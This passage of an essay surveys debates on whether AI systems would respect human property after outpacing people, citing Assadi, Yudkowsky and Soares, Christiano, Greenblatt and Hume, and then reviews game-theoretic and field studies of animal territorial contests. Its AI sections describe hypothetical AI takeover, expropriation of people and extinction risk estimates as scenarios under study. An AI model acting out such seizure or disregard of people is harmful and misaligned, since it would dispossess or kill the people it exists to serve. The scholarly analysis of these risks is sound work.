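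People might not always have something to offer AI systems. Salib and Goldstein admit that if human work lost all its value, the AI systems' best strategy would again be to seize what people own. Selling land or minerals would protect people only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted.

They think human work could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could inspect a warehouse in ten minutes. The inspection would cost it about $167 in lost earnings, so it would do better to pay a person $20 to spend an hour doing it. But if the AI could run a second copy of itself for less than $20, it wouldn't need the person.

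### Property without human labour

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considered a future in which robots had little use for human workers. He compared people in that future to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mainly want low prices and neighbours who won't steal. Hanson concluded that sharing a law with the robots matters more than sharing their values. He thought people would be safest if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people.

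Hanson explained why robots would keep such a law in a follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which quotes an essay he wrote in 1994. In the essay, he argued that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but hold back because they know that blond people might be next. Organising the first massacre takes a lot of effort, but it makes later ones easier to organise, so everyone has more to fear. A group with friends and business partners throughout society would also hear of the plan early and could suggest another victim. Hanson therefore wanted robots to live and work among people, and in *Chalmers Reply #2* he urged people to make less of the distinction between "them" and "us".

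Guive Assadi developed this argument in January 2026. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs and so has a commercial interest in AI progress. He imagines a future in which AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own land, shares and bonds. People may do no useful work and live on income from what they own, which could include anything except the AI systems.

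Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion even without federal holdings. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. They don't, partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next. People would then work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

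Assadi calls secure property a focal point, in Schelling's sense. In the hawk-dove game, an intruder holds back because the owner might hurt it. Assadi's AI holds back because of how everyone else would react, so its C, the harm it risks in a conflict, could be large even if people couldn't fight at all.

Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview, he said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

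Expropriation alone did not cause the catastrophe these figures describe. Russia had just fought the First World War and was in the middle of a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Taking property from people who produced nothing would not directly reduce output, so Assadi's argument depends on how much doing so would frighten everyone else.

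Suppose an AI owns 100 units of wealth and would get 5 more as its share if AI systems seized everything people own. It should refuse to take part only if it expects the precedent to cost it more than 5% of its own wealth. As AI systems grow richer, human property becomes smaller relative to what they already own, which helps Assadi's case. His case is weakest if AI systems can seize human property while people still own nearly everything.

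AI systems might also lack whatever makes people respect property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concludes that people are probably safe if the forces that keep law stable would work on any agent. They may be less safe if those forces depend on human traits such as empathy or conformism.

Assadi thinks the forces are general, because secure property isn't an innate human value. Hunter-gatherers often require a successful hunter to share his kill, and may mock, shun or even murder one who refuses. Yet large societies that differ in most other ways protect property. This is good evidence that property rights don't need a special human instinct. But the hunters' sharing rule is also stable, and a person who lived on dividends would do badly under it.

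### Why not take only from the useless?

Filan raised the objection to Assadi that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Productive AI systems would then stay safe and keep investing, while people would lose everything.

Assadi replies that the AI systems doing useful work today will eventually become useless themselves. He imagines three kinds of system, A, B and C, from least to most capable. The A systems may do valuable work now, but once better ones replace them, they will be in the same position as people, with savings but nothing to sell. Anyone who expects to become useless therefore has a reason to oppose a rule that lets others take from the useless.

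This works only if AI systems care about what happens to their property after they stop working. An AI that wanted paperclips would care, since its savings could still be used to buy them, but one that wanted only to finish its current task might not. The AI systems must also expect to become obsolete, which they might not if they could always be upgraded. Assadi raised this possibility himself and asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought that would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, but nobody designed the human brain that way.

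Even if some AI systems were so capable that they never had to worry about becoming obsolete, Assadi thinks they would still worry about the weaker systems working for them, which might strike or demand higher wages if the strongest robbed people. Filan pointed out that the strongest could kill the weaker systems and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might destroy the computers first. An efficient economy might also always need small, cheap AI systems for simple work, in which case the strongest would soon have to build more of the kind they had killed.

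Filan also worried that if a single AI took human property, others would have less reason to hold back. He supposed that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking human property. With 100 AI systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would take some is about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another.

He expects AI systems to end up controlling most property whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose what they own in them. But he thinks AI systems would be unlikely to take everything from everyone.

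Assadi adds that property rights would encourage companies to make AI systems that share human goals. If an AI could keep its wages, its maker could recover the cost of training only by building an AI that wanted to repay it. Filan replies that a company able to build such an AI could presumably make it do whatever else the company wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi answers that later AI systems may drift away from the values of the first ones, and property rights would still protect people if that happened.

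### Rival rules and the speed of AI development

Assadi's argument fails if AI systems would gain more from switching to another rule than the switch would cost them. He considers three alternatives:

- Only a single superintelligence has property rights.
- Only agents with superhuman skill at coordination have them.
- Only AI systems have them, simply because they are AI systems.

He doubts that AI systems would choose the last of these, since most ways of dividing the world into groups don't lead to war. But he thinks denying AI systems rights would make the division more obvious.

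Assadi doesn't expect AI systems to be such superb coordinators that they could act as one. They would still have secrets and struggle to make binding promises, and reading each other's code might not help much because neural networks are hard to interpret. Even a jointly built AI of the kind Shulman suggested might contain a flaw that one of its makers had hidden.

A large gap in skill also doesn't have to end in theft. Amazon coordinates far better than someone selling ice cream on a beach, and the seller is still safe from it. But both answer to a government much stronger than either of them, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Assadi concedes that technologically advanced societies have sometimes taken everything from weaker ones, especially when the two had never shared a legal system.

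A single superintelligence would be the hardest case. It would have no trading partners to frighten and no stronger AI to fear, so Assadi accepts that it would have no practical reason to leave people their property. So it matters how likely one AI is to get far ahead of all the others. This could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips.

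Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and r = 2. Doubling the total effort makes them four times as efficient. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but they work four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

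Assadi thinks r in recent AI research is about equally likely to be above or below 1. But recent progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. During a software explosion, the number of chips would be fixed and the AI systems would have to produce their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%. In the interview, he also gave a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction or something similar even if AI systems have property rights, and guessed that the risk might be twice as high without those rights.

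Assadi calls the available estimates of r extremely noisy. In other fields where progress is easy to measure, such as soybean yields, r has usually been below 1, but estimates for the semiconductor industry run from 2.5 to 5. His 5 to 10% chance of an explosion is therefore a personal judgement. Someone who thought AI systems could make much better use of a fixed supply of chips could reasonably choose a higher number.

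Even if there is no explosion, the argument works only if AI systems join the economy gradually. Assadi expects this because their abilities are so uneven. In January 2026 he noted that they could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight, and that they weren't ready to replace even junior programmers. They would therefore work alongside people for some time, accumulate property and come to depend on the laws that protect it. The programming example has quickly become outdated, since AI agents now often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If other gaps close as fast, AI systems might stop needing people before they own much, particularly if lawmakers are slow to let them own anything.

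## The case that such norms cover only those who can retaliate or bargain

Assadi's argument depends on several AI systems wanting rules among themselves, and on those rules covering people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, doubt that either will happen. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems might respect property, but only the property of agents who could hurt them or offer them something.

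Some arguments for this view are about incentives and would apply to any agents in the same position, whatever their minds were like. Others are predictions about AI systems in particular. The two kinds need different premises, so refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the other.

### One AI, or several acting as one

Yudkowsky and Soares first question whether there will be an AI society. A breakthrough might let one AI overtake its rivals and control the world. Several AI systems might build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one AI if the copies don't seriously compete with each other. A million copies working towards the same end would therefore not be the wary property owners that Assadi's argument requires.

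They say this prediction about how AI will develop is hard to make. They conclude only that a plan is off to a bad start if it depends on AI systems struggling to coordinate.

Soares made some of the same arguments in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). One commenter on the post put the chance of there being several competing groups of AI systems at no more than 80%, but doubted that the competition would do people much good. The commenter pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought each other, and this didn't save the people they colonised.

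### Deals that leave people out

Suppose there are many AI systems and they do need rules. Two of them could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for them to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans couldn't put up much of a fight.

Suppose everything people own is worth 10 units to two equally strong AI systems. Neither gains anything if they respect human property, but each gains 5 if they split it. Either rule keeps the peace between the two systems, so if they were choosing a rule from scratch, they would choose to split.

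But existing law might already protect people, and the two AI systems would then have to agree on when to abandon it and how to divide the gains. If this had a one in five chance of leading to a fight in which each lost 30 units, each would lose 6 units on average in order to gain 5. Both would do better to leave the law alone. The argument for excluding people is therefore strongest where AI systems can change the rules without fighting each other.

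An AI might also worry that if it robbed people, other AI systems would think it was a thief and refuse to deal with it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. In their view, AI systems could likewise violate people's property rights and still respect each other's, without contradiction. They think all the AI systems would much prefer this to pretending that slow-moving humans control almost everything on Earth.

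This reply depends on how AI systems would judge one another. The farmer's neighbours learn nothing about his honesty when he takes the eggs, because nobody expected him to ask the hen. People, however, hold their property under laws that AI systems might also be using. An AI that broke those laws would at least show that it breaks rules when it can get away with it. Assadi thinks this would alarm other AI systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would worry them no more than taking the eggs worries the farmer's neighbours.

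They add that AI systems might not have to guess at each other's intentions. If one AI could inspect another's mind, it could check whether the other planned to steal from it. If their minds were hard to read, they might redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI, as Shulman suggested.

People couldn't take part in such a deal, because they probably couldn't design a trustworthy mind to propose, and they couldn't tell a fair proposal from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that human minds are clever enough to spot every swindler, though some minds may be.

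The argument from inspection requires the most of AI systems, and Assadi and Byrnes both doubt that these systems could verify each other as well as it requires. A commenter on Soares's post likewise saw no clear reason why AI systems would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. If inspection didn't work, AI systems would have to rely more on reputation, and robbing people would be riskier. But the systems would still have no positive reason to include people who had nothing to offer.

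### A city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They can predict this without knowing the date of the revolution or the new form of government, because the original arrangement is so obviously unstable.

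This is another argument about incentives. It holds only if the gap between AI systems and people is about as wide as the gap between people and mice, and nobody else enforces the mice's rights. Human law does protect some owners who can't defend themselves. A baby can own a house, for example, and a guardian who steals it may go to prison. But other adults enforce the guardian's duties, and they have a reason to care about babies because they were all babies once. The humans in the city lack that reason to protect mice, since they have never been mice and never will be.

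The mice might also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* doubted that a society could respect dogs' property rights, because if dogs were allowed to trade, someone would cheat them out of everything. An AI much cleverer than people might likewise get their land through contracts they willingly signed.

### Why we don't trade with ants

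Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to have too little to offer to be worth trading with. A common way to make this point is to say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that ants could do plenty of work worth trading for.

A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. For that price, a colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Ants would be even better value inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers, where people struggle to work.

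Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes ago. Even a simple deal, in which ants leave the house and we don't kill them, would benefit both sides. AI systems will be able to talk to us, so the communication obstacle won't apply to them.

This is a good reply to the idea that the strong never trade with the weak, but it does not show that the weak get good terms. An AI would pay people to move out of its way only if that were cheaper than removing them, which would get cheaper as the AI grew more powerful. Grace concedes that AI systems may eventually find people less useful than we would find ants we could talk to, though she thinks this might take longer than many assume.

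In a post written partly in response to Grace, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could take them apart and build a better trading partner from their atoms. We keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful than a cow. We used to need horses too, and their numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car.

Yudkowsky makes a related point about comparative advantage, the principle Salib and Goldstein rely on. It shows that a country can gain more by trading than by working alone, but not that it gains more by trading than by taking the other country's land. Europeans who arrived in the Americas could sometimes gain more from the land than from the labour of the people living on it.

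People might still be able to hurt an AI by building another superintelligence to compete with it. In the hawk-dove game, an owner is safer if it can hurt an intruder. But Soares thinks this ability would give even an indifferent AI a reason to kill people, because killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman replied that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. If Soares is right, the power to retaliate protects people only when an attacker can't destroy that power by striking first.

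### Hume on creatures who cannot resist

The philosopher David Hume made a much older version of the argument in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that people respect property only because doing so is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they wanted, nobody would bother to divide things up. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them without asking who owned it.

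Hume then imagined a rational species living among us, so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

In the hawk-dove game, this means the stronger side loses nothing by fighting (C = 0), so even the smallest prize is worth taking. Hume's creatures are rational and can follow orders, so being able to talk to us would not be enough to protect them. They would have to offer something we couldn't get by ordering them to hand it over.

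The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, reads Hume as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape its conventions. On this reading, weaker creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they neither take part in the conventions nor benefit from them.

Hume thought humans plainly stood in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans' much greater power had tempted them to see themselves in the same position towards the "Indians", and that they had thrown off justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. This example casts doubt on his expectation that the strong would treat the weak gently.

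Two of Hume's other remarks are more hopeful. He observed that men were strong enough to keep women from owning anything, and in many nations did, but that women could usually win over enough men to break the alliance. By analogy, people might keep some rights if they had allies among the AI systems. Hume also thought that the rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as each group came to depend on the others. This fits Hanson's advice to mix people and robots, but there is little reason for hope if the dependence later ends.

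### Would an AI be slightly kind?

Even if all of this about incentives is true, AI systems might still spare people if they have even a little of what Hume called humanity. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued for this possibility in the comments on Soares's post. He thought an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but he put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%.

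Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and we willingly spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment and respecting gods that most of us don't believe in. Christiano expected AI preferences to be messy too, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all.

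He thought an AI was more likely to kill people for some other reason than out of pure indifference:

- AI systems at war with each other might take what people need in order to win. A few days' delay would cost AI systems as a whole almost nothing, but it could be decisive for one side in a war. Christiano considered this the likeliest cause of human extinction after a takeover.
- A fairly weak AI might kill many people because it couldn't take over or stay in power otherwise.
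- An AI might dislike humans, be too impatient to wait, or want the Earth in particular.

The first of these is awkward for Assadi, because he relies on competition between AI systems to keep people safe, and Christiano thinks that competition is what would most probably kill people.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but said it might then build an improved imitation of humanity and let the actual humans die. He also didn't expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could win quickly.

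He and Yudkowsky discuss slight kindness further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference. If it did, and spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

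Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes, without predicting any of them, to show that an AI can care about people in a great many ways, few of which would give people a good life. The AI's other preferences would also interfere with its care for people. Humans who love nature might still rid it of parasites that eat their victims alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter them.

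In a related exchange with Soares, Christiano objected that kindness doesn't have to be so precise. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you normally try something else. This seems right about ordinary kindness, and an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human wishes to learn that people don't want to die. The list of strange outcomes is better evidence that slight kindness wouldn't give people a good future than that it wouldn't keep them alive.

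Shulman agreed with almost everything Christiano said. He argued that the difference between dying and getting a small share of the universe matters a great deal, because most people care more about whether their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies. He also suggested that an AI with no kindness might keep people alive to study or trade, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it didn't.

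Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research roughly estimates an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient, be caught up in an industrial race, or never act on such a minor wish. These estimates give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight motives exist and are enough to stop the AI's industrial expansion from killing people. After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover itself, he guesses that about half of all people would die and that the chance of extinction is around 25%.

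Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader shared many of his intuitions but couldn't get above a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even slightly.

### A preference is not a convention

If Christiano is right, an AI would spare people because it prefers to, rather than because it follows a convention. An AI that follows a convention holds back because of what it expects other agents to do. A kind AI would spare people whatever it expected others to do, even if nobody could ever punish it.

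Let k be the value that an AI places on people keeping what they have. If people can't fight back and nobody else will defend them, C is zero, and the AI spares them when k is greater than V. If V is a billionth of everything the AI could ever have, a k of two billionths is enough. This protection would remain even if the gap in power were huge or a single AI won. But it depends entirely on what the AI happens to want, and the fact that one AI spares people gives other AIs no reason to do so.

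In a conversation with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the AI safety writer plex argued that AI systems that devoted fewer resources to looking after humans would gradually outcompete those that devoted more. A rule that each AI must look after 100,000 conscious humans wouldn't help much, because each would comply using as few resources as possible. In plex's view, people would be safe only if the most powerful AI systems jointly committed to protecting them and punished any that broke that commitment.

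Using a billionth of one's resources on people is a very small disadvantage, so the argument matters mainly if competition is intense or sparing people takes more resources than Christiano and Greenblatt expect. If it does apply, people would need both kinds of protection. Some AI systems would have to care about them, and those systems would need a convention among themselves to stop the rest.

A preference also leaves the AI to decide what people get. That would matter less if the AI valued boundaries themselves, as Carlsmith's law-abiding sect does. A commenter on Soares's post thought that AI systems trained on human culture would probably come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone, as it would a species of intelligent octopuses. The commenter allowed that even then humanity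 might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence, with no prospect of anything larger.

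## Why owners usually win in nature: convention or strength

Animals have no laws or shared ideals, yet when they compete for territory, the owner usually wins. Kokko and colleagues list examples from sea urchins to mammals. Biologists have argued about the reason since the 1970s, and it matters to people who may one day face AI systems stronger than themselves. If intruders give way simply because the other animal was there first, a convention can protect a weak owner. If owners win because strong animals take and keep territories, the evidence from animals favours Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI systems to respect only those who can hurt them or offer them something.

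### The speckled wood butterfly

The most famous evidence for a convention comes from Nick Davies, who watched speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the summer of 1976. Some males perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females, while others patrol the canopy and occasionally come down. When a second male entered an occupied patch, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the intruder left. In an interview with Hari Sridhar, *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), Davies said he then marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pen and ran four tests.

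- He took owners away. In every case a newcomer settled in the empty patch and began to defend it, so the intruders really had wanted the patches.
- He waited for a newcomer to settle and then released the old owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes and the old owner had held the patch for hours.
- He released captured owners onto patches that were still empty. They all quickly took up their territories again, which suggested that a spell in the net had not disabled them.
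- He tried to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing. He managed this only five times. When the two males finally met, they fought far harder than an owner and an intruder normally would.

The Bourgeois rule predicts all of this. A butterfly becomes the owner after a few minutes of possession, and two butterflies that both believe they are the owner will both fight. Davies hadn't read Maynard Smith and Parker's theory when he started, but theorists eagerly cited his results as an example of a dispute settled by an uncorrelated asymmetry.

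His third test, though, showed only that a netted male could reoccupy an empty patch, not that it could beat a male that had spent the same time in the sun. In 1998 Stutt and Willmer asked whether the hottest males always win. A butterfly warms up in a sunspot and may cool down in a net, so Davies might have reversed which male was the stronger fighter when he swapped their roles. He had not considered this, because the males in the canopy were in warm sunshine too.

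Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund then tested both explanations in experiments on two physically different populations of the species. Their *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004) reports that neither temperature nor residency as an arbitrary cue decided the contests. Their results suggested that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that each win makes a male more likely to win again. They concluded that settling contests by a truly arbitrary rule might be rare or non-existent in the wild.

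Other work on the species supports this. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) describes males filmed fighting aggressively over sunspots, in encounters that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) describes contests between inexperienced males in which neither was clearly the owner. The more active and exploratory males tended to win, while age and body shape had little influence. In field observations reviewed in *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), an owner that left its patch voluntarily for a while typically won it back from whoever had moved in. Davies found the reverse when he removed owners himself.

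Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary explanation too quickly, and suspects that ownership usually goes with a real difference in fighting ability. He thinks the intruders at Wytham left within seconds because the patches weren't worth a fight. Vacancies came up so often that most canopy males eventually got a patch.

In the hawk-dove game, this means V was very small. C was probably small too, since *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, a 2016 review of butterfly contests, describes them as chases without any apparent physical attack. A small C can still exceed a tiny V, which would explain why one of the butterflies gave way. It doesn't explain why the intruder gave way rather than the owner, because a rule that owners give way would have avoided a fight equally well.

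### Owners with more to lose

An owner can also win because the territory is worth more to it than to the intruder. Davies had expected to find this in his butterflies. He had studied pied wagtails and suspected that a bird which had learned its way around a territory would be harder to remove.

John Krebs tested the idea on great tits in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, published in 1982. He removed resident pairs, let replacements move in and then released the original residents. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. The fights became fiercer as the replacements' stay lengthened, up to a point, and then became milder.

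If the pairs had followed a simple rule that the current occupant is the owner, the replacements would have counted as owners as soon as they moved in. The gradual change makes more sense if the replacements came to value the territory more each day. Fights would then be worst when both pairs had about equally good reasons to persist. Davies suggested that sunspots are different because they move. A sunspot can travel 20 or 30 metres over the woodland floor in a day, so its owner never gets to know the place well.

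Kokko and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of this kind and found that most of those comparing ownership with fighting ability had concluded that fighting ability mattered more. Strong effects of ownership appeared mainly in three situations:

- The contestants were roughly the same size.
- Stronger animals had accumulated as owners.
- Holding the place made an animal a better fighter, as when it could defend itself from inside a burrow.

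Leimar and McNamara likewise think that owners win mainly because they are stronger or put a higher value on winning. This weakens the case from animals that ownership alone protects the weak. People would certainly care a great deal about keeping the Earth, but caring more helps an animal by making it persist longer in a contest it has some chance of winning.

### The rule that nature hardly uses

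If ownership were a pure convention, some species ought to follow the opposite one. The anti-Bourgeois rule is equally stable in the hawk-dove game, but in 2006 Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species reported to follow it. The reports, both from 1976, concerned a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*, and captive goldeye, a freshwater fish. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams questioned the spider case in 1998, and goldeye may behave differently in the wild.

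The usual explanation for this rarity is infinite regress. If owners always gave way, each animal that took a territory would have to hand it to the next arrival. Maynard Smith argued that such a population would have no time to breed.

The reverse rule can survive even though it is wasteful, as a small example shows. Suppose two animals meet repeatedly over a resource worth 4 per round to whoever ends up with it. Each time it changes hands, the animal taking it over loses 1, and so does the animal giving it up. Under the Bourgeois rule the owner stays put, and the pair gain 4 per round between them. Under the reverse rule they swap places every round, which reduces their joint gain to 2. But an owner who refused to leave would have to fight, and with C = 10 it would average −3 from the fight, compared with −1 from leaving. It therefore does better to give way and take the resource back next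 round.

In *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014) modelled this with a fixed probability, w, that each pair meets again, and included the losses from taking and relinquishing ownership. When w is high enough relative to those losses, Bourgeois can become the only stable convention, as the regress argument predicts. But when fighting does little harm, repeated meetings can make the reverse rule stable where everyone would otherwise have fought. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt concluded that infinite regress helps Bourgeois-like conventions evolve but is "no panacea".

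Another possibility is that animals often make mistakes about who owns what, for example when an owner is briefly away. Suppose that owners always know their role but an intruder wrongly believes itself the owner with probability θ. Two anti-Bourgeois players will then sometimes both hold back, and an agent that stands firm can take the prize from under them. In the basic hawk-dove game, this raises the requirement for the reverse rule from C > V to

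C > V(1 + θ)/(1 − θ).

If intruders are mistaken a fifth of the time, C must be more than 1.5 times V. Mistakes also harm Bourgeois players, since two players who each believe they are the owner will fight.

Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues built fuller models of such mistakes in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (2014). They found that mistakes by intruders can make the Bourgeois rule stable under a wider range of conditions. In repeated contests, mistakes also help the rule evolve in cases where it would otherwise evolve only if owners were naturally more likely to win fights. But they did not think mistakes could fully explain why the reverse rule is extremely rare.

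### Owners, floaters and vacancies

Kokko and colleagues looked for the missing explanation in how animals live between contests. Their model divides a population into owners, which breed, and floaters, which can't breed until they get a territory. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and all offspring start as floaters. Owners die of background causes at rate μ_T, and floaters at rate μ_F. When an owner dies of these causes, the nearest floater takes over its territory.

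Floaters also inspect occupied territories, at rate v. At each meeting, the owner defends with probability x and the floater challenges with probability y. If only one of them is willing to fight, it gets the territory. If neither is, one of them gets it at random. If both are, they fight with equal chances of winning, and the loser dies with probability d.

The model has no fixed V or C, which removes the inconsistency that Kokko and colleagues saw in the original game.

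Suppose that owners always defend. Each challenge gives a floater a 1/2 chance of a territory and a d/2 chance of death, so challenging wins 1/d territories for every death. A floater that only waits finds vacancies at some rate q and dies at rate μ_F, so waiting wins q/μ_F territories for every death. Challenging is therefore better only if

q < μ_F/d.

The number of vacancies each floater finds depends on how many others are waiting. If there are n floaters per territory, then q = μ_T/n, and the population settles at

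n = (1 − μ_T)/(μ_F + vdy).

When floaters challenge more often, more of them die, which improves the prospects of those that wait. One of the paper's examples sets v at 10 and both background death rates at 0.5, and assumes that half of all losers die. In that case, floaters should challenge if they would find fewer than one vacancy per unit of time.

| How often floaters challenge | Floaters per territory | Vacancies per floater | Better choice |
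|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.5 | Challenge |
| 10% of meetings | 0.5 | 1 | Either |
| Every meeting | 0.09 | 5.5 | Wait |

The population settles where floaters challenge owners in 10% of meetings. If only a tenth of losers die, the threshold rises to five vacancies. Even when every meeting leads to a fight, each floater finds only 1.5 vacancies, which is below the threshold, so the fighting never stops.

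Although neither owners nor floaters have any advantage in a fight, they respond differently when floaters die in failed challenges. The surviving floaters become cautious, while owners have even more reason to defend, because fewer floaters remain to challenge them and a territory that few others challenge is worth more.

The model allows four stable end states.

- No respect: owners always defend and floaters always challenge. This is likely when fights are rarely fatal and floaters die young without finding many territories, so that they have little to lose.
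- Partial respect: owners always defend and floaters challenge some of the time.
- Complete respect: owners always defend and floaters never challenge. This requires μ_T > 1/(1 + d), so if half of all losers die, owners must die of other causes at more than two-thirds of the rate at which they breed.
- The reverse rule: owners always leave. This is likely when owners die quickly, floaters live long and find many territories, and fights are dangerous.

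A population is never stable if neither owners nor floaters are ever willing to fight. But the reverse rule, under which owners yield to floaters, is stable wherever partial or complete respect for ownership is, so the model doesn't fully solve the old puzzle of why owners usually win. The state a population reaches depends on where it starts.

Kokko and colleagues thought the most plausible starting point was a population with no respect for ownership yet, where every meeting led to a fight. They drew 1,000 random sets of parameter values, with death rates and d between 0 and 1 and v between 0 and 10, and followed evolution from there. The population evolved full or partial respect in 592 cases, kept fighting in 398, and adopted the reverse rule in only 10. In those ten cases, owners' background death rate was on average 44 times that of floaters, which the researchers considered extremely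 unlikely in nature.

The random values don't describe a sample of real species, so the model doesn't predict that 59% of species should respect ownership. The ratio of 592 to 10 is more informative, because it suggests that the reverse rule could be nearly absent even if owners weren't stronger. This result assumes that populations began by fighting.

Kokko and colleagues then added differences in strength. They assumed that half of all animals were born strong, that a strong animal always beat a weak one, and that each animal knew only whether it was an owner or a floater. In their example, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of meetings when all animals were equally strong, but in about 23% when strength differed. The rate fell because 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters, so a challenge was less likely to succeed.

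Stronger animals end up as owners in this model, and their strength makes intruders more cautious, but most of that caution was there without it. In other cases, strength turned constant fighting into partial respect, though the change was sometimes small. With d = 0.35, floaters still challenged 78% of the time even when the stronger animal was certain to win.

Maynard Smith and Parker had asked whether a label alone could settle a contest. Kokko and colleagues showed that ownership could do so without differences in strength or territory quality, but it did so because being an owner changes an animal's life. An owner can breed and a floater can't, and deaths affect their prospects differently. This makes the convention in their model less arbitrary than a rule that whoever faces the sun gives way.

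### Fights that never happen

If Kokko and colleagues are right, biologists may have underestimated the role of conventions by focusing on fights. A floater that respects ownership usually won't challenge the owner, so an observer who records only fights will miss most of the evidence. In a study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish, Turner (1994) left out the 95% of cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

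Suppose that intruders retreat from 95 of 100 meetings and that the other five lead to fights, which each side wins about half the time. A researcher who counts only fights will report that ownership makes no difference, although owners kept their territory in 97 or 98 of the 100 meetings. Counting every retreat can lead to the opposite mistake because, as Grafen pointed out, some animals that flee from an owner may have wandered in by accident and never meant to challenge it.

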